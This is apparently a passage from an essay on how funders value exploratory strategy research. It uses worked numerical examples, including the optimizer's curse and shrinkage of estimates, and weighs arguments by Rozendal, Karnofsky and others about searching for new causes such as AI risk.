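In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described an opposite bias, which they called the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest of several uncertain estimates will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. That option is likely to be good, but the person is also likely to have overestimated its value.

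Suppose ten programmes are each worth 100 units, and the funder's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 50. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 177 on average. A funder who chooses that programme will get 100 units, which is on average about 77 fewer than estimated.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards the value of a typical programme:

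Corrected value = typical value + w × (estimate − typical value)

In the simplest case, where the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the weight w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. When the estimates are very reliable, w is close to 1 and the estimates barely change. If the two variances are equal, w is 0.5. With a typical value of 100, C's estimated 400 then shrinks to 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 250. A round of search with a 0.1 chance of finding C gains 0.1 × (250 − 100) = 15 units on average, still more than its cost of 10.

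But funders don't act on everything they learn. They may have nobody to run the new programme, or their trustees may prefer the old one. If the funder adopts C only half the times a search finds it, the round gains 7.5 units and is no longer worth its cost. At the corrected value of 250, the search breaks even only if the funder adopts C at least two thirds of the times it is found.

The table adds these corrections one at a time. The last row allows for the opposite mistake, in which the funder underestimates how much there is to find:

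| Assumptions about one round of search | Value before cost | Worth 10 units? |
|---|---|---|
| C is not in the model | 0 | No |
| 0.1 chance of finding C, worth 400 | 30 | Yes |
| C is really worth 250 | 15 | Yes |
| The funder also adopts C only half the time | 7.5 | No |
| The chance of finding C is also 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 15 | Yes |

If the 7.5 in the fourth row is correct, the standard calculation undervalues the search but still leads to the right decision. Someone who raised the estimate from zero to 30 would overvalue the search by a factor of four and waste money.

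The optimizer's curse affects familiar programmes too. The funder chose A because it looked best, so A's estimate of 100 may also be too high. If A is really worth 80, a search that finds a C worth 250 gains 17 units instead of 15. Estimates for new ideas should usually shrink more than estimates for familiar ones because they have less evidence behind them. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research's falling estimates for work on high blood pressure illustrate this.

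Testing a new option before adopting it recovers some of the lost value. Suppose C's corrected value of 250 is the average of two equally likely cases, in which it is worth 450 or 50. A funder who can learn which case is true will adopt C only if it is worth 450. The average gain from finding C then rises from 150 units to 175, before subtracting the cost of the test.

### Who makes the estimates

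Much of the published case for strategy research comes from people who do it or encourage others to. Rozendal and colleagues wrote their essay for Convergence, a strategy research organisation, partly to explain why someone should found such an organisation. They also recommend that donors give more to the field. This doesn't make their reasons wrong, but a funder should expect researchers to notice the benefits of their own work more readily than its failures. If a find would gain 300 units, and applicants put the chance of success at 0.1 when it is really 0.05, they will value the search at 30 units when it is worth 15.

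The staff of an established programme such as A may also exaggerate its benefits, which would make C look worse by comparison. It isn't obvious which side exaggerates more, though claims about strategy research are probably harder to check than claims about, say, a health programme with measurable results. Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge that the value of a specific strategy project is hard to judge even after it has finished, because its effects are difficult to trace.

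Funders may also allow for discovery without calculating its value, for example by giving a promising researcher a salary with no fixed agenda or setting aside part of a budget for unusual ideas. Open Philanthropy's prizes for new causes are direct evidence that at least one large funder was willing to pay for options that weren't on its list. Rozendal and colleagues advise donors to practise hits-based giving, which means backing many projects and expecting a few great successes to make up for the rest. A donor who does this already takes discovery into account, even if a spreadsheet would put its value at zero.

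Adding a formal estimate of discovery value could count the same benefit twice if the funder's judgement already includes it. Suppose a funder has intuitively added 15 units to a search's value because it might find something unexpected. If an adviser points out that the spreadsheet omits discovery and adds another 15, the total for discovery will be 30 units instead of 15. Before adding an estimate, the funder should check whether its original judgement already included discovery.

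### For and against funding more exploration

Rozendal and colleagues base their argument on the state of the field rather than on a flaw in a formula. In their view, people who want to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) have a fairly clear goal but don't yet know how to achieve it. They point out that researchers changed the field's priorities after realising that AI and synthetic biology might threaten humanity's survival, and they expect further research to find more such considerations.

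Rozendal and colleagues support this with a model in which the total value of strategy research follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first because the questions are vague and tangled. It speeds up as each answer suggests new questions, then slows again once researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. They conclude that strategy research deserved a higher priority in 2019 than other work on existential risk. But under this model, an immature field could still be on the slow first part of the curve, where another project adds little. To show that more funding would produce much more value, they would need evidence that the field had reached the steep part, and they don't offer a way to measure that.

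They also think strategy research is less likely than direct action to do harm, because it gives general advice and leaves time to correct mistakes. A direct action such as approaching policymakers in the wrong way could make them less willing to listen to anyone later. However, they think some strategy projects very likely waste resources, and say that people who expect a dangerous development soon have more reason to act on their current best guess.

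A commenter, Max, replied that many crucial considerations probably remain undiscovered, but that researchers have almost exhausted those they can reliably find with this kind of research. If so, an incomplete list of considerations is weaker evidence that more searching would be valuable. In the Oklahoma research, students who returned to a problem after a week mostly produced variations on their earlier ideas, although there were still plenty of good ideas to find. Students trained to analyse shortages in general came up with about 1.5 new categories of solution in a second session, compared with 0.7 for students without training. A field whose searches keep finding nothing may likewise need new methods more than additional money.

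Max added that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do so, but warned that foundational research can take time to produce results. The reviews of the field's later output haven't settled the question because they differ on which ideas count as discoveries.

Another commenter thought that very rich funders should regularly spend a million dollars on projects that most people consider crazy. A large budget makes it easier to survive a long run of failures, but it doesn't justify funding projects that cost more than their expected value. If each search costs 10 units and is worth 7.5, a funder who pays for 100 of them should expect to lose 250.

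Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, doubts that the most creative people should spend their time looking for "unknown unknowns". He would rather they work on hard questions that people have already posed, such as how difficult it will be to align advanced AI with human intentions, or what a realistic best case for the transition to such AI would look like. He thinks these questions need just as much creativity, and very few people were working on them when he wrote. He accepts that searching for something entirely new could be more valuable.

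Karnofsky observes that effective altruism's main causes and crucial considerations all date from its earliest days or before. He knew of no comparable discovery in more than a decade, although the people who made the first ones were still around. This is a reason to lower the estimated chance of finding C, but a weaker one if the field has also grown less interested in looking, or if recent discoveries haven't had time to gain recognition.

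Karnofsky also argues that if this century will probably bring AI powerful enough to transform the world, we are unlikely to find a more important cause. A wiser civilisation with well-designed AI would be better placed to solve any other problem we discover. He compares this to being in mortal danger, when escaping is almost certainly the right goal whatever you learn later.

On this argument, the funder's best known option is already very good. If A were worth 350 units instead of 100, finding a C worth 400 would gain only 50, and a round of search with a 0.1 chance of success would be worth 5 units instead of 30. But the argument mainly applies to the search for new causes. Someone who already prioritizes AI may still be missing the best way to make it go well, or may be funding work that makes things worse.

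Karnofsky's third point is that people may find new considerations while working on questions already on the list. Suppose a study will reveal whether Programme B works, and also has a 0.05 chance of finding C. With C at 400, the study's expected result is 0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 140 = 153 units. That is 53 more than choosing A at once, compared with 30 for a dedicated search that is twice as likely to find C. The standard calculation would value the study at 40, so this calculation can underestimate ordinary research too.

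The comparison depends on how useful the posed question is. If B's upside is only 90, learning whether B works is worth nothing by itself. The study is then worth 15 units, all from the chance of finding C, and the dedicated search is better. So Karnofsky's advice is strongest when important unanswered questions could change what people do. A funder who has run out of such questions has more reason to look for new ones.

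*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* agrees with Karnofsky that too few people work on the big known questions. It calls for models that combine estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve and how hard it will be to align. Its author is more than 70 per cent confident that such work deserves more effort relative to other alignment work. This supports more strategy research, but mostly the kind that the standard calculation can already value, so a funder could accept it without believing that anyone underestimates the value of discovery.

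### A biased formula and a biased budget

A formula undervalues discovery if it leaves out a gain that research might produce, and the example of Programme C is enough to show this for a fixed menu. Showing that funders spend too little on discovery would require comparing what another unit of money would achieve in exploratory research with what it would achieve elsewhere. The experiments on missing options can't provide that comparison, because they measure neither the cost of having professionals find an option nor the value of the next-best grant.

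The small size of the field isn't enough to show that discovery is undervalued either. Karnofsky estimated that all the organisations he knew of employed fewer than 20 people full-time on questions like his, and *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* gave a similar figure for people building overall models. Both estimates are several years old, and 80,000 Hours now puts the number of dedicated macrostrategy researchers in the dozens. The field might be small because funders are missing an opportunity, but it might also be small because few people can do this work well, or because most who try find nothing useful.

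Budgets can be too small even when nobody has underestimated anything. Suppose a search costs 10 units and would bring each of two funders an average gain of 7.5 units. A funder that counts only its own gain shouldn't pay for the search alone, but together the two would gain an average of 15 units. Sharing the cost would solve this problem. Better estimates of the value of discovery wouldn't help, because the funders' estimates are already right.

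A funder could get more direct evidence by using a lottery to choose among proposals it finds almost impossible to rank, then comparing what happened to the questions it funded and those it didn't. This would help to separate discoveries that the grants caused from those that somebody would have made anyway. If the funder already records in advance which decisions each project might change, its staff could also record how likely they think a change is. If projects they gave a 5 per cent chance changed a decision 15 per cent of the time, they would have been underestimating discovery. The funder would still need to estimate how much better the changed decisions were.

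Collecting enough results would take patience. In the basic example, the funder needs to know whether the chance of success is above one in thirty. Ten projects will all find nothing 35 per cent of the time if the true chance is one in ten, and 71 per cent if it is only one in thirty, so ten failures would be weak evidence against further searching. With 30 projects, the figures are 4 per cent and 36 per cent, so finding nothing would be much more informative.

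If the optimizer's curse has halved the gain to 150 units, the break-even chance rises to one in fifteen. At that chance, thirty projects would all find nothing 13 per cent of the time, making it harder to tell a worthwhile search from one that only breaks even. A single funder might need decades to collect this much evidence, but a group of funders could do it sooner by recording their predictions in the same way and sharing the results.
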